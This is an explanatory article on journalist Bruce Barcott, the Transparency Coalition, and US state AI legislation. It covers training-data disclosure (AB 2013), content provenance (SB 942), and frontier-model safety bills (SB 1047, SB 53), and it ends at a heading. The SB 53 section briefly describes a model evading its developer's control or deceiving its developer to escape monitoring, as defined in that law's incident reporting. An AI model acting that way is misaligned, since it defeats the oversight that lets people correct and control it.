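# Bruce Barcott's Transparency Coalition coverage of US state AI laws

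## Barcott, the Transparency Coalition and how they track state AI bills

Bruce Barcott is an American journalist and author who runs editorial work at the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for state AI laws and reports on their progress. He became known for writing about the environment and drug policy. Since about 2023 he has covered state bills on what AI developers must disclose, how they must label AI-made content, what safety duties they owe and how their chatbots may treat users.

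Barcott's coverage focuses on the states because Congress has not legislated on most AI issues. It has passed some narrow measures, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which targets intimate images, real or AI-made, published without the subject's consent. The only widely recognized framework for AI risk in general was released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Companies are free to ignore it, as Barcott pointed out in the October 2026 Transparency Coalition article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, but state lawmakers have begun using it as a baseline for binding standards.

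After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 17 AI bills in September 2024, Austin Jenkins of the news site Pluribus News wrote that state lawmakers did not want to be caught unprepared, as they had been on data privacy and social media. The Transparency Coalition (2024) quoted Jenkins at length in a post about its own role in the story.

Federal officials have since tried to slow the states down. The Senate rejected a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but that December President Trump created a task force to challenge such laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating more. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, put the 2025 total at 159 AI laws in 46 states. Brennen directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University (NYU), which publishes a yearly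 summary of state technology law.

### Barcott's career

Barcott grew up in Alaska, California and Washington State, studied at the University of Washington and spent ten years as a writer and editor at *Seattle Weekly*. He then did magazine work for *Outside*, *National Geographic* and *The New York Times Magazine*. In 2004 the Society of Environmental Journalists picked his *Times Magazine* cover story on the Bush administration's changes to the Clean Air Act as the year's best explanatory reporting. Of his earlier work, that story is probably the closest to what he does now, explaining to lay readers what a dense piece of regulation would change.

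Barcott's three main books are *The Measure of a Mountain* (1997), about Mount Rainier, *The Last Flight of the Scarlet Macaw* (2008), about a woman's campaign to save a rare bird, and *Weed the People* (2015), about legal marijuana. He won a Guggenheim Fellowship in nonfiction in 2009. He has co-hosted a news podcast for the cannabis website Leafly.

Barcott recalled in August 2025 that he had at first hated AI, ignored it and hoped it would pass. By then, he said, he had spent two years with a nonprofit group informing lawmakers about it. His staff biography in the Transparency Coalition's *TCAI Experts* (2025) gives his title as "Editorial Lead" and his job as making AI accessible to non-technical readers. He still used that title on his newsletter's home page in 2026. Most of his colleagues on the staff list are engineers and product managers; the others work in marketing and fundraising.

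### A campaign group with a news page

Rob Eleveld, the chief executive, and Jai Jaisimha founded the coalition. Both come from the software industry. According to the Transparency Coalition's 2025 profile, *About us*, Eleveld served as a US Navy submarine officer and later ran Whitepages, an online directory company, and its spin-off Ekata, which Mastercard bought in 2021. Jaisimha holds a doctorate in electrical engineering with a focus on AI, and worked at Microsoft, AOL and RealNetworks between start-ups. The organization solicits donations on its website and has a fundraising adviser, but *About us* names no donors.

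The group consists of two legal entities. The Transparency Coalition itself is a 501(c)(3), the tax-code category for charities, which can accept tax-deductible gifts but can lobby only within limits. It does research and public education. The Transparency Coalition Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), which can lobby much more freely, and it exists to influence legislation. Both work from the same principles. One is that the country needs "guardrails with real teeth". Another is that small businesses and copyright holders should decide who uses their data, through opt-in or licensing. This principle is directly relevant to the group's case for disclosing training data (the text, images and other material from which developers build a model).

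The Transparency Coalition can draft a bill, look for a legislator to sponsor it, testify for it and then report on what happened. In October 2024 it was writing model legislation and identifying possible sponsors in more than half a dozen states. Jaisimha had testified that year for California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, keeps a public log of who speaks at California hearings. Its entry *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)* lists nine appearances on eight bills between April 2025 and July 2026, on subjects from automated decision systems to companion chatbots. Three were on Tuesday, 22 April 2025, and appear to be the ones the coalition covered on its own news page under a headline that began "Big Tuesday in Sacramento".

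Barcott does tell his readers about this. His October 2026 article covers new laws on outside audits of AI developers in California, Illinois and Virginia, and it has a passage on the coalition's involvement: team members gave input on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones. (CalMatters logs no appearance on either California audit bill. It also warns that government records have no standard name for an organization, so nine is best read as a minimum.)

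One advantage of the arrangement for readers is that people who worked on a bill's language know it closely. The drawback is loaded wording. The Transparency Coalition's *In the news*, a series of headlines and summaries from the spring of 2025, calls Utah's law on mental health chatbots "a win for transparency". When Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed an AI bill, the coalition attributed the veto to "a massive lobbying push by corporate tech and Silicon Valley venture capitalists" and said the lobbyists wanted to prevent any safeguards at all. That is a strong claim about motive, and the summary leaves out the governor's own reasons.

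None of this makes the basic facts unreliable. Bill numbers, vote counts and signing dates are easy to check, and Barcott's audit article links each bill to LegiScan, a public database of legislation. But words like "landmark" and "critical" are a participant's judgments, as is the choice of which bills to cover.

### The four formats, and how a bill moves

The coalition's most regular product is a weekly update that summarizes legislative activity by state. The 9 May 2025 issue covered California, Texas, Nebraska and New York. The previous week's issue reported that the Take It Down Act had cleared Congress and that a Texas bill had received its first Senate hearing. To follow these updates, readers need to know the stages a bill goes through, and the coalition's stories from that spring illustrate nearly every stage.

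After a legislator files a bill, the leadership sends it to a committee, which hears witnesses and may amend the bill, approve it or take no action. Most bills die in committee. Washington State's HB 1168, an AI transparency bill, was well received at two committee hearings in 2025 but died; the coalition blamed the tech lobby and a state budget shortfall. In California, bills that would cost the state more than a modest amount face an extra hurdle. The appropriations committees put them in the "suspense file" and later decide on all of them in a single hearing. Three AI bills were in the file in May 2025, and the coalition published an explainer on what "suspense" meant.

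A bill that passes committee goes to a vote of the full chamber, called a floor vote, and then has to repeat the process in the other chamber. The Texas House passed its main AI bill by 146 to 3, but the bill still had to pass a Senate committee and the full Senate. In Washington, a bill to protect children from addictive apps passed the Senate and then stalled in a House committee. Once both chambers pass a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, usually only with a supermajority.

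The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA, is also a good example of the second format, the plain-language guide. The coalition called it the most talked-about AI bill of 2025. Partway through the session, its backers revised it so heavily that the coalition published a new guide, to "TRAIGA 2.0", explaining what the bill would now do. The new guide was useful because someone who had read only about the first version would have had the wrong idea of the act that Texas eventually passed. Few news outlets explain a bill once, let alone again after a rewrite. The coalition also published a question-and-answer guide to HB 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act, which it called "one of the most important AI bills in the nation".

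The coalition also groups bills from different states by topic. In mid-March 2025 it built a tracker for bills that would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The tracker listed 11 bills from 10 states. An article on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people, covered a longer period, with at least 50 state laws since 2019 and another 38 bills in 18 states in 2025. Grouping bills by topic shows when an idea is spreading, which is hard to see from the weekly updates.

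The Transparency Coalition's 2025 annual report summarizes every new state AI law, state by state, in 29 pages. Announcing it on 30 October, the Transparency Coalition (2025) said deepfakes were the most active subject, with new laws in fifteen states. Eight states had acted to keep human professionals in charge of health care, and five had passed safeguards for AI products aimed at children. The report also includes some unusual laws, such as Illinois's requirement that community colleges use human instructors and an Arkansas law that gives ownership of an AI system's output to the person who wrote the prompt, not the developer.

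### How many AI laws did the states pass in 2025?

The announcement called the report the most comprehensive analysis to date and gave a headline count of 73 new laws. Other organizations counted the same year and reached very different totals. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the government-relations firm MultiState, counts AI-related bills across the country. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts only measures likely to create compliance duties for private companies that build or use AI. Brennen's center at NYU counts enacted laws and puts those about data centers in a separate column.

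| Who counted | What and when | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI-related bills, 2025 | 1,200 in 50 states | – |
| Transparency Coalition | AI-related bills and laws, January to late October 2025 | nearly 600 in 45 states | 73 in 27 states |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private AI developers and users, 2025 | 210 in 42 states | 20 |
| Brennen | AI laws without data centers, all of 2025 | – | 159 in 46 states |

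Different cut-off dates explain fewer than half of the 86 laws that separate the two totals. The coalition stopped counting in late October, and governors can still sign bills in November and December. But the NYU center already had 121 AI laws from 39 states by 1 July 2025, almost four months before the coalition reached 73 from 27. NYU added 38 more over the rest of the year. Even if all 38 came after the coalition's cut-off, which is very unlikely, at least 48 laws of the difference must come from different ideas of what an AI law is.

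The Future of Privacy Forum's low number is easier to explain. The coalition counted Kansas and Oregon laws that ban foreign AI systems such as DeepSeek from state computers. Neither law regulates how private companies build or run their products, so the Forum's rule should exclude both, along with the Illinois law on college instructors. The Forum's 20 also includes "enrolled" bills, which have passed both chambers but may not have been signed.

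The coalition's definition was not consistently narrower than NYU's, since it was broader on chatbots. The coalition credited California, Maine, New York and Utah with 2025 laws on AI chat products. Brennen counted only California and New York, having looked for laws on companion chatbots, systems built to sustain a human-like relationship with the user. A law that makes a business tell customers they are talking to a machine counts under the coalition's definition but not under Brennen's.

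The counts do give roughly similar passage rates. About 12% of the bills on the coalition's list became law, as did between 9% and 10% of those on the Forum's. MultiState counted nearly 100 laws from just over 600 bills in 2024, or around 16%. Most of the bills in a headline about a thousand AI bills will therefore fail.

### The 2026 figures

By 3 April 2026, the coalition had counted more than 1,500 AI-related bills from 45 states, two and a half times as many as it had found in the first ten months of 2025. *AI Regulation News Today* (2026), a briefing from the technology agency Tech Jack Solutions, repeated the 1,500 figure. Some of the growth is real. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described legislators turning away from broad AI acts and toward separate bills for areas such as health care, mental health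 and employment, which produces more bills. Repeat counting may also explain some of the growth. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, so many 2025 bills were still alive in 2026, and a tracker has to decide whether to count them again.

Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 of a year before. They came from 29 states, down from 39. Brennen suggests that federal pressure may have limited the number of states taking part, but acknowledges that the states that held back show no simple pattern of party or federal funding. Legislative schedules may also explain some of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Ten legislatures that had not yet passed an AI law were also still in session on 1 July, including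 California's, which later passed several.

By the end of October the coalition had a full-year report for 2026, and Barcott used its data in his article on audits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, published its own survey on 1 December. Jones (2026) announced it in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, which gives no total but reports that nearly every state with an active session had introduced AI legislation. That is consistent with the coalition's count of 45 states. The two groups interpret the activity differently. Barcott presents Illinois's new requirement for yearly outside audits as a foundation for safeguards that the public urgently needs. The CCIA presents it as part of an increasingly fragmented set of state rules that raises costs and calls for "a consistent national approach".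 Neither group is neutral, so the facts they agree on, such as what Illinois passed, are probably reliable.

### The AI Humanist

Barcott publishes his own opinions separately in *The AI Humanist*, an email newsletter he launched in August 2025. The newsletter states that its opinions are his alone and do not reflect the coalition's position. Barcott compared the separation to his time chairing the board of a youth hockey league, saying he has many thoughts about hockey that don't belong on a children's league website. He acknowledged that many of the newsletter's topics would grow out of research he still does for the coalition. He also said that he uses AI tools for research but not for writing.

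The tone is much more opinionated than that of a legislative update. Barcott called ChatGPT Health "a terrible idea to fill a desperate need" in January 2026. Over the following weeks, he wrote about a trip to hear Judge Alsup on the limits of AI copyright claims and praised Anthropic for needling OpenAI in its Super Bowl commercials. He has also used the British Post Office scandal to illustrate automation bias, the habit of trusting a computer over a person.

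On 20 January 2026, Barcott drew on his statehouse coverage for a newsletter post, "Stopping AI personhood before it starts", about state bills to deny legal personhood to AI systems. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a corporation, which can own property and be sued. When Barcott launched the newsletter, he listed the coming fight over AI personhood among his planned subjects. The post's title sounds like a call to action, but in the line beneath it he asks whether such bills are needed: "Is that really necessary? Well..." The coalition's bill guides don't use this noncommittal tone.

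Idaho enacted the first of these laws in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026, two months after Barcott's post, Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 to 2. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues for keeping options open and counts twelve states where legislators have introduced such bills. One is Wisconsin, where AB 959 would have barred AI systems from marrying and declared that they are not conscious, sentient or self-aware. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also calls the laws premature and too categorical. It objects that they close the question permanently while Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model, Claude, as "deeply uncertain".

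"Permanently" is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal a statute. A better objection is that the bills tend to conflate AI consciousness with legal personhood. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whether an AI system is conscious is a scientific and philosophical question that lawmakers cannot settle by voting. Lawmakers can grant or refuse legal personhood, and the post treats that as a harder decision with costs and benefits on both sides, though it also advises against making a lasting decision for now.

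Some supporters of the bills have religious motives, while others want to protect children or make sure a human is held responsible for harm an AI system does. Responsibility for harm is the most practical of these concerns, and a state can address much of it without taking a position on consciousness. California did so in 2025 with a law, listed in the coalition's annual report, that bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

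## Disclosure of training data and labelling of AI-made content

Two of the coalition's top priorities in California in 2024 were transparency bills, and Governor Newsom signed both that September. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to build a generative AI system. SB 942 requires the larger developers to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce.

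### The case for an ingredients list

The Transparency Coalition's *Input Safeguards* starts from the data science saying "garbage in, garbage out". If a model's answers are only as good as its data, then businesses choosing an AI product and people deciding whether to trust a service with sensitive information both need to know about that data. The coalition adds that secrecy lets developers hide any unauthorized use of copyrighted works or private information.

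When Newsom signed AB 2013, Eleveld also argued in the Transparency Coalition's *Big win for AI transparency* (2024) that better control and curation of training data produces better outputs, and so models that the public can trust. The article adds that although the law covers only systems available in California, anyone in the world can read the information once a developer posts it on its website.

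AI researchers support the point about secrecy. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarized a court brief in which they warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, copyrighted or illegal material, and "benchmark contamination". Contamination means that a model has already seen a test's questions, which inflates its score.

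Eleveld compared the disclosure to the nutrition label on a cereal box, which describes the contents without giving away the recipe. A developer can likewise describe its data without handing it over. The Transparency Coalition's *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration* sets out such a label as a form with 16 fields, which a developer would fill in for each dataset. The form covers the dataset's name, owner, size, category and license, the dates of collection and use, and whether the developer used synthetic (computer-generated) data. If the dataset contains personal information, the developer would also have to say whether people opted in and whether it anonymized the information before training.

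One permitted answer in the license type field is "Fair Use claim", which refers to the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A developer that had trained on novels without paying for them would have to enter that answer beside the dataset's name.

The coalition also compares the declaration to a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the risks of a company's software or services. It hopes businesses will come to expect a declaration with every AI model, whether or not a regulator asks for one. It wants legislation as well, so that a developer that published a false declaration would be breaking the law.

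### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013, now codified in the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, is much less demanding than the coalition's form. It applies to generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, whether free or paid. The developer must post documentation on its own website before each release or substantial modification. "Developer" includes a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, and the law has no size threshold. The law firm Goodwin (2026) therefore advised companies well outside the AI industry to check whether the law covers them.

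The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, covering twelve items. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity or aircraft operation. It also exempts defense or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

The coalition's explainer lists nine items, covering ten of the twelve because it merges two kinds of consumer data. It omits the use of synthetic data and the dates when the developer first used the datasets, though the coalition's own form includes both. More importantly, it leaves out the exemptions, how the state would enforce the law, and the permission to give the size of datasets "in general ranges", so readers would expect a stricter law than the one Newsom signed.

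OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems in less than a page, which shows how little a developer may choose to publish.

| Required item | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers; no names |
| How the data serves the system's purpose | Helps systems understand "human language and the world" |
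| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens (small units of content, such as pieces of words) |
| Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain |
| Purchased or licensed | Partners give access to some data; nothing on purchases or licenses |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
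| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it |
| Cleaning or processing, and why | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy; steps to reduce personal information |
| Collection period | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI discloses the dates, its use of synthetic data and the fact that it trains on users' content unless they opt out. The law requires it to say whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, but OpenAI says only that the data "may" include them. A novelist who suspects that OpenAI used her books can't tell from the statement whether it did, and a buyer can't use the statement to choose between two OpenAI models.

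OpenAI publishes more when a law requires it. Under European rules, it issued the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which identifies a single model and covers the types and quantities of data used to train it. The European Commission had prescribed a template for these summaries, and California has none. The coalition was right that a disclosure made for one place is available everywhere, but in this case Californians may be learning more from what the EU requires than from what their own state does.

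Other developers have been similarly vague. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's statement as one brief text covering everything from advertising to YouTube, though it discloses that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information. Anthropic's statement is the most detailed of the three. Johnston still reviewed it scathingly in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, after running it through an AI-text detector and getting a score of 100%.

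Johnston's better criticisms concern the content of Anthropic's statement. Anthropic gave the size of its data as "billions of tokens", though Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. It referred readers to its model documentation for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. The statement's list of sources has no obvious category for the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned. Even so, Johnston thought the statement might be the best in the industry. Goodwin noted that many other developers had been waiting for these early examples and will probably copy them.

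### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

AB 2013 contains no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The coalition correctly says the law gives consumers and competitors "an avenue for enforcement," but Shen and colleagues explain that private parties can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, and can win only restitution or a court order.

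In January 2026 Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun any enforcement. The state's Justice Department had already requested money to monitor and enforce the requirement, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

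xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted its complaint, which called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the state would be taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

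The speech claim has the widest implications, and it depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
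- Under the *Zauderer* test, which takes its name from a Supreme Court case, a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures that are not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but wrote that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" of its speech claim as the case developed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused the case in the meantime, but developers still have to publish their summaries. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger other disclosure laws, including California's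 SB 53 on frontier models.

California's lawyers told the appeals court that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI has posted a statement that describes its data in broad groups. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, the trade-secret claim becomes much weaker. That seems right, but it means the law is easier to defend in court when it requires less informative disclosures. If California insisted on the names of datasets, copyright owners would get information they could use, but xAI would have a much stronger case.

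The industry's other main complaint is cost. Goodwin (2025) called assembling comprehensive dataset records one of the biggest difficulties in complying, and xAI told the court that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data. A full inventory could be expensive, but a page like OpenAI's can't have been, so cost is mainly an objection to a stricter law than the one California is now applying.

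### Three disclosure fallacies

Legislators accepted some of AB 2013's vagueness to get the bill passed. Shen and colleagues trace how, after industry objections, legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges and limited the bill to generative AI. The researchers, all at Stanford, favor transparency but argue that laws like AB 2013 rest on three mistaken assumptions about what disclosure achieves.

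The researchers call one problem the specification gap, in which lawmakers require information that cannot serve their stated goals. An author who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book needs what the researchers call membership access, the ability to submit the text and get a yes or no. No current policy requires this, and OpenAI opposes it, as Wu reported from a legislative hearing (*OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, 2025).

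This gap weakens the coalition's claim that disclosure will expose the use of copyrighted and private material. The coalition's own form covers the owner and license of every dataset, which would help a publisher that owns a named collection but would do little for an author whose book is somewhere in a dataset copied from much of the web.

The same analysis weakens the "garbage in, garbage out" argument. The coalition wrote that whether a system's outputs are useful and fair "depends entirely" on its training data, which is too strong. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can compensate for a skewed dataset, for example by giving extra weight to under-represented views during training. They conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. The coalition could make the weaker claim that data matters a great deal, which nobody in the dispute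 denies.

A disclosure law has an enforcement gap when nobody checks compliance. The researchers argue that food labelling, the coalition's favorite comparison, has this gap and so weakens the coalition's case. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. If regulators struggle to check food, which a laboratory can test, they will find AI training data much harder to check. An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot confirm what share of the data was copyrighted, or even that a particular source was in it.

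A developer that admits to using pirated books also risks a copyright suit that could cost far more than $2,500, so it has good reason to write only that its data "may" include them. This is a serious problem for the coalition's belief that a legal duty "weeds out the bad actors". The coalition's best answer is the SOC 2 comparison. An independent auditor with access to the data could check a declaration in a way the public can't, but AB 2013 doesn't require an audit.

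Even accurate, well-enforced disclosures may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Few people read privacy policies, and few would read a complete account of a training set. Those who did might find no better product to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Companies can also respond by over-reporting. When sesame became a declared allergen in American food, more products listed it because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty.

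This criticism applies to the coalition's picture of the informed customer. The coalition can reasonably reply that its form is aimed partly at businesses that deploy AI, whose purchasing departments can study documents that a consumer would ignore. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can interpret them for everyone else. Johnston suggests that disclosure can help even if nobody reads it, because a company has to find out what data it has before describing it, though he doubts that Anthropic did so.

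### SB 942 and labels on AI-made media

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, deals with the content that AI models produce, rather than the training data addressed by AB 2013. It applies to providers whose publicly accessible generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so it does not require a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, though other laws do.

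A covered provider has three main duties. It must offer users the option of a visible label, which the act calls a "manifest" disclosure, and it must put a hidden, or "latent", disclosure in the content whether or not the user wants one. It must also run a free public tool that checks whether its own system made or altered a file.

The hidden disclosure is a form of provenance data, which is attached to a file and records where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. Under the California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), the disclosure should, to the extent feasible, identify the provider, the system and version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. Enforcement is firmer than under AB 2013, although only public authorities can sue, as Morgan Lewis (2026) noted.

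The act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, delayed it to 2 August 2026. LexBlog attributed the delay to alignment with the EU's AI Act. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, called its arrival the start of "a quiet revolution" for the internet. The National Law Review's *California's Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026) described the act in July 2026 as SB 942 amended by AB 853, so the amended version appears to be the one in force.

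AB 853 also extended the duties to companies that do not make AI systems. From 1 January 2027, online platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data in the content they carry and show it to users. They must let users view or download the data and may not remove it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853*. Sites that host AI models for download may not distribute systems that lack the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must embed provenance data by default, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*. The camera rule helps photographers show that their pictures are real.

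Provenance data is often stored as metadata, which travels with a file but is not part of the picture itself. A website can strip it out just by compressing an uploaded image, even if no one intends to deceive. From 2027, the platform rule will make it illegal for large platforms to do this.

Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. Suppose someone fakes a politician's speech with a popular video generator and declines the optional visible label. They then play the video on a screen, record it with software that adds no provenance data and upload the recording. The recording has no provenance metadata for the platform to detect. A watermark, a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, is more likely to survive, but cropping, added noise or another AI model can damage it.

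Each provider's detection tool has to recognize only that provider's own output, so a journalist with a suspicious video may need to try several. If none of them finds anything, the video could still have come from a smaller provider or from a model that someone runs at home. The rule for hosting sites should make unlabelled models harder to obtain from 2027, but it does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

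## Safety rules for the most powerful models

In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 and, the same weekend, vetoed SB 1047, a far more ambitious AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. Morgan Lewis' *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (2024) contrasts the two decisions. SB 1047 would have set the precautions that companies must take when building frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since then all derive from it. Barcott's October 2026 article covers yearly outside audits, a part of SB 1047 that legislators were slow to bring back.

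### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as mass-casualty events, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill also included independent yearly audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

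Wiener had weakened the bill before it reached Newsom. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047* attributes this to pressure from the tech and business lobby. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices only after a model had caused harm. The bill remained contested. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* lists the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board and Anthropic as supporters. Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill as a threat to innovation.

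Newsom praised the bill's goals but objected that it lacked an empirical analysis of AI systems and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill sorted models by size, so a large model that drafted emails would have faced the same rules as one that helped run a power grid. This objection is fairly weak for the harms the bill targeted, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon has that ability regardless of how most customers use it. A year later, Newsom signed a law that also sorts models by size.

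In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz scoffed at Newsom for calling that year's other AI bills "thoughtful" and described SB 1047 as mainly a transparency bill. That description downplays the bill's shutdown requirement, which went well beyond disclosure.

The coalition does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, and Barcott does not seem to have written about it at the time. The coalition was busy with AB 2013, which it called one of the first serious efforts to put safeguards around training data (Transparency Coalition, 2024). Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the coalition joined the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and other groups in a letter urging him to sign AB 2013.

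### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Three of them later summarized their advice as "trust but verify" in a statement included in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first.

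The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

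Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk it finds and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers, rather than the state, set the danger thresholds. The state can fine developers for not following their own frameworks, so a developer with a vague framework has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

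A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize in the report their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public cannot see these summaries.

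Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it, as well as harm on the catastrophic scale. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

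The whistleblower rules are narrow too, protecting only employees whose job involves managing the risk of such incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists contractors as protected, but a California Legislature bill analysis shows that legislators had removed them.

The same analysis probably explains why published accounts disagree about the maximum fine. The statute allows up to $1 million per violation, with no higher rate for repeat offenders, after legislators cut the bill's maximum from $10 million. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives the maximum as US$10 million for repeated violations. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to face it.

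The coalition does not seem to have published a guide to SB 53 like the ones it wrote for the Texas and New Mexico bills. Barcott also left SB 53 out of his October 2026 account of California's audit laws. This is a significant omission because SB 53 contains the safety duties that an auditor in California would want to check. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes how California legislators repeatedly proposed audit requirements for AI systems without enacting one.

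### New York and Illinois follow

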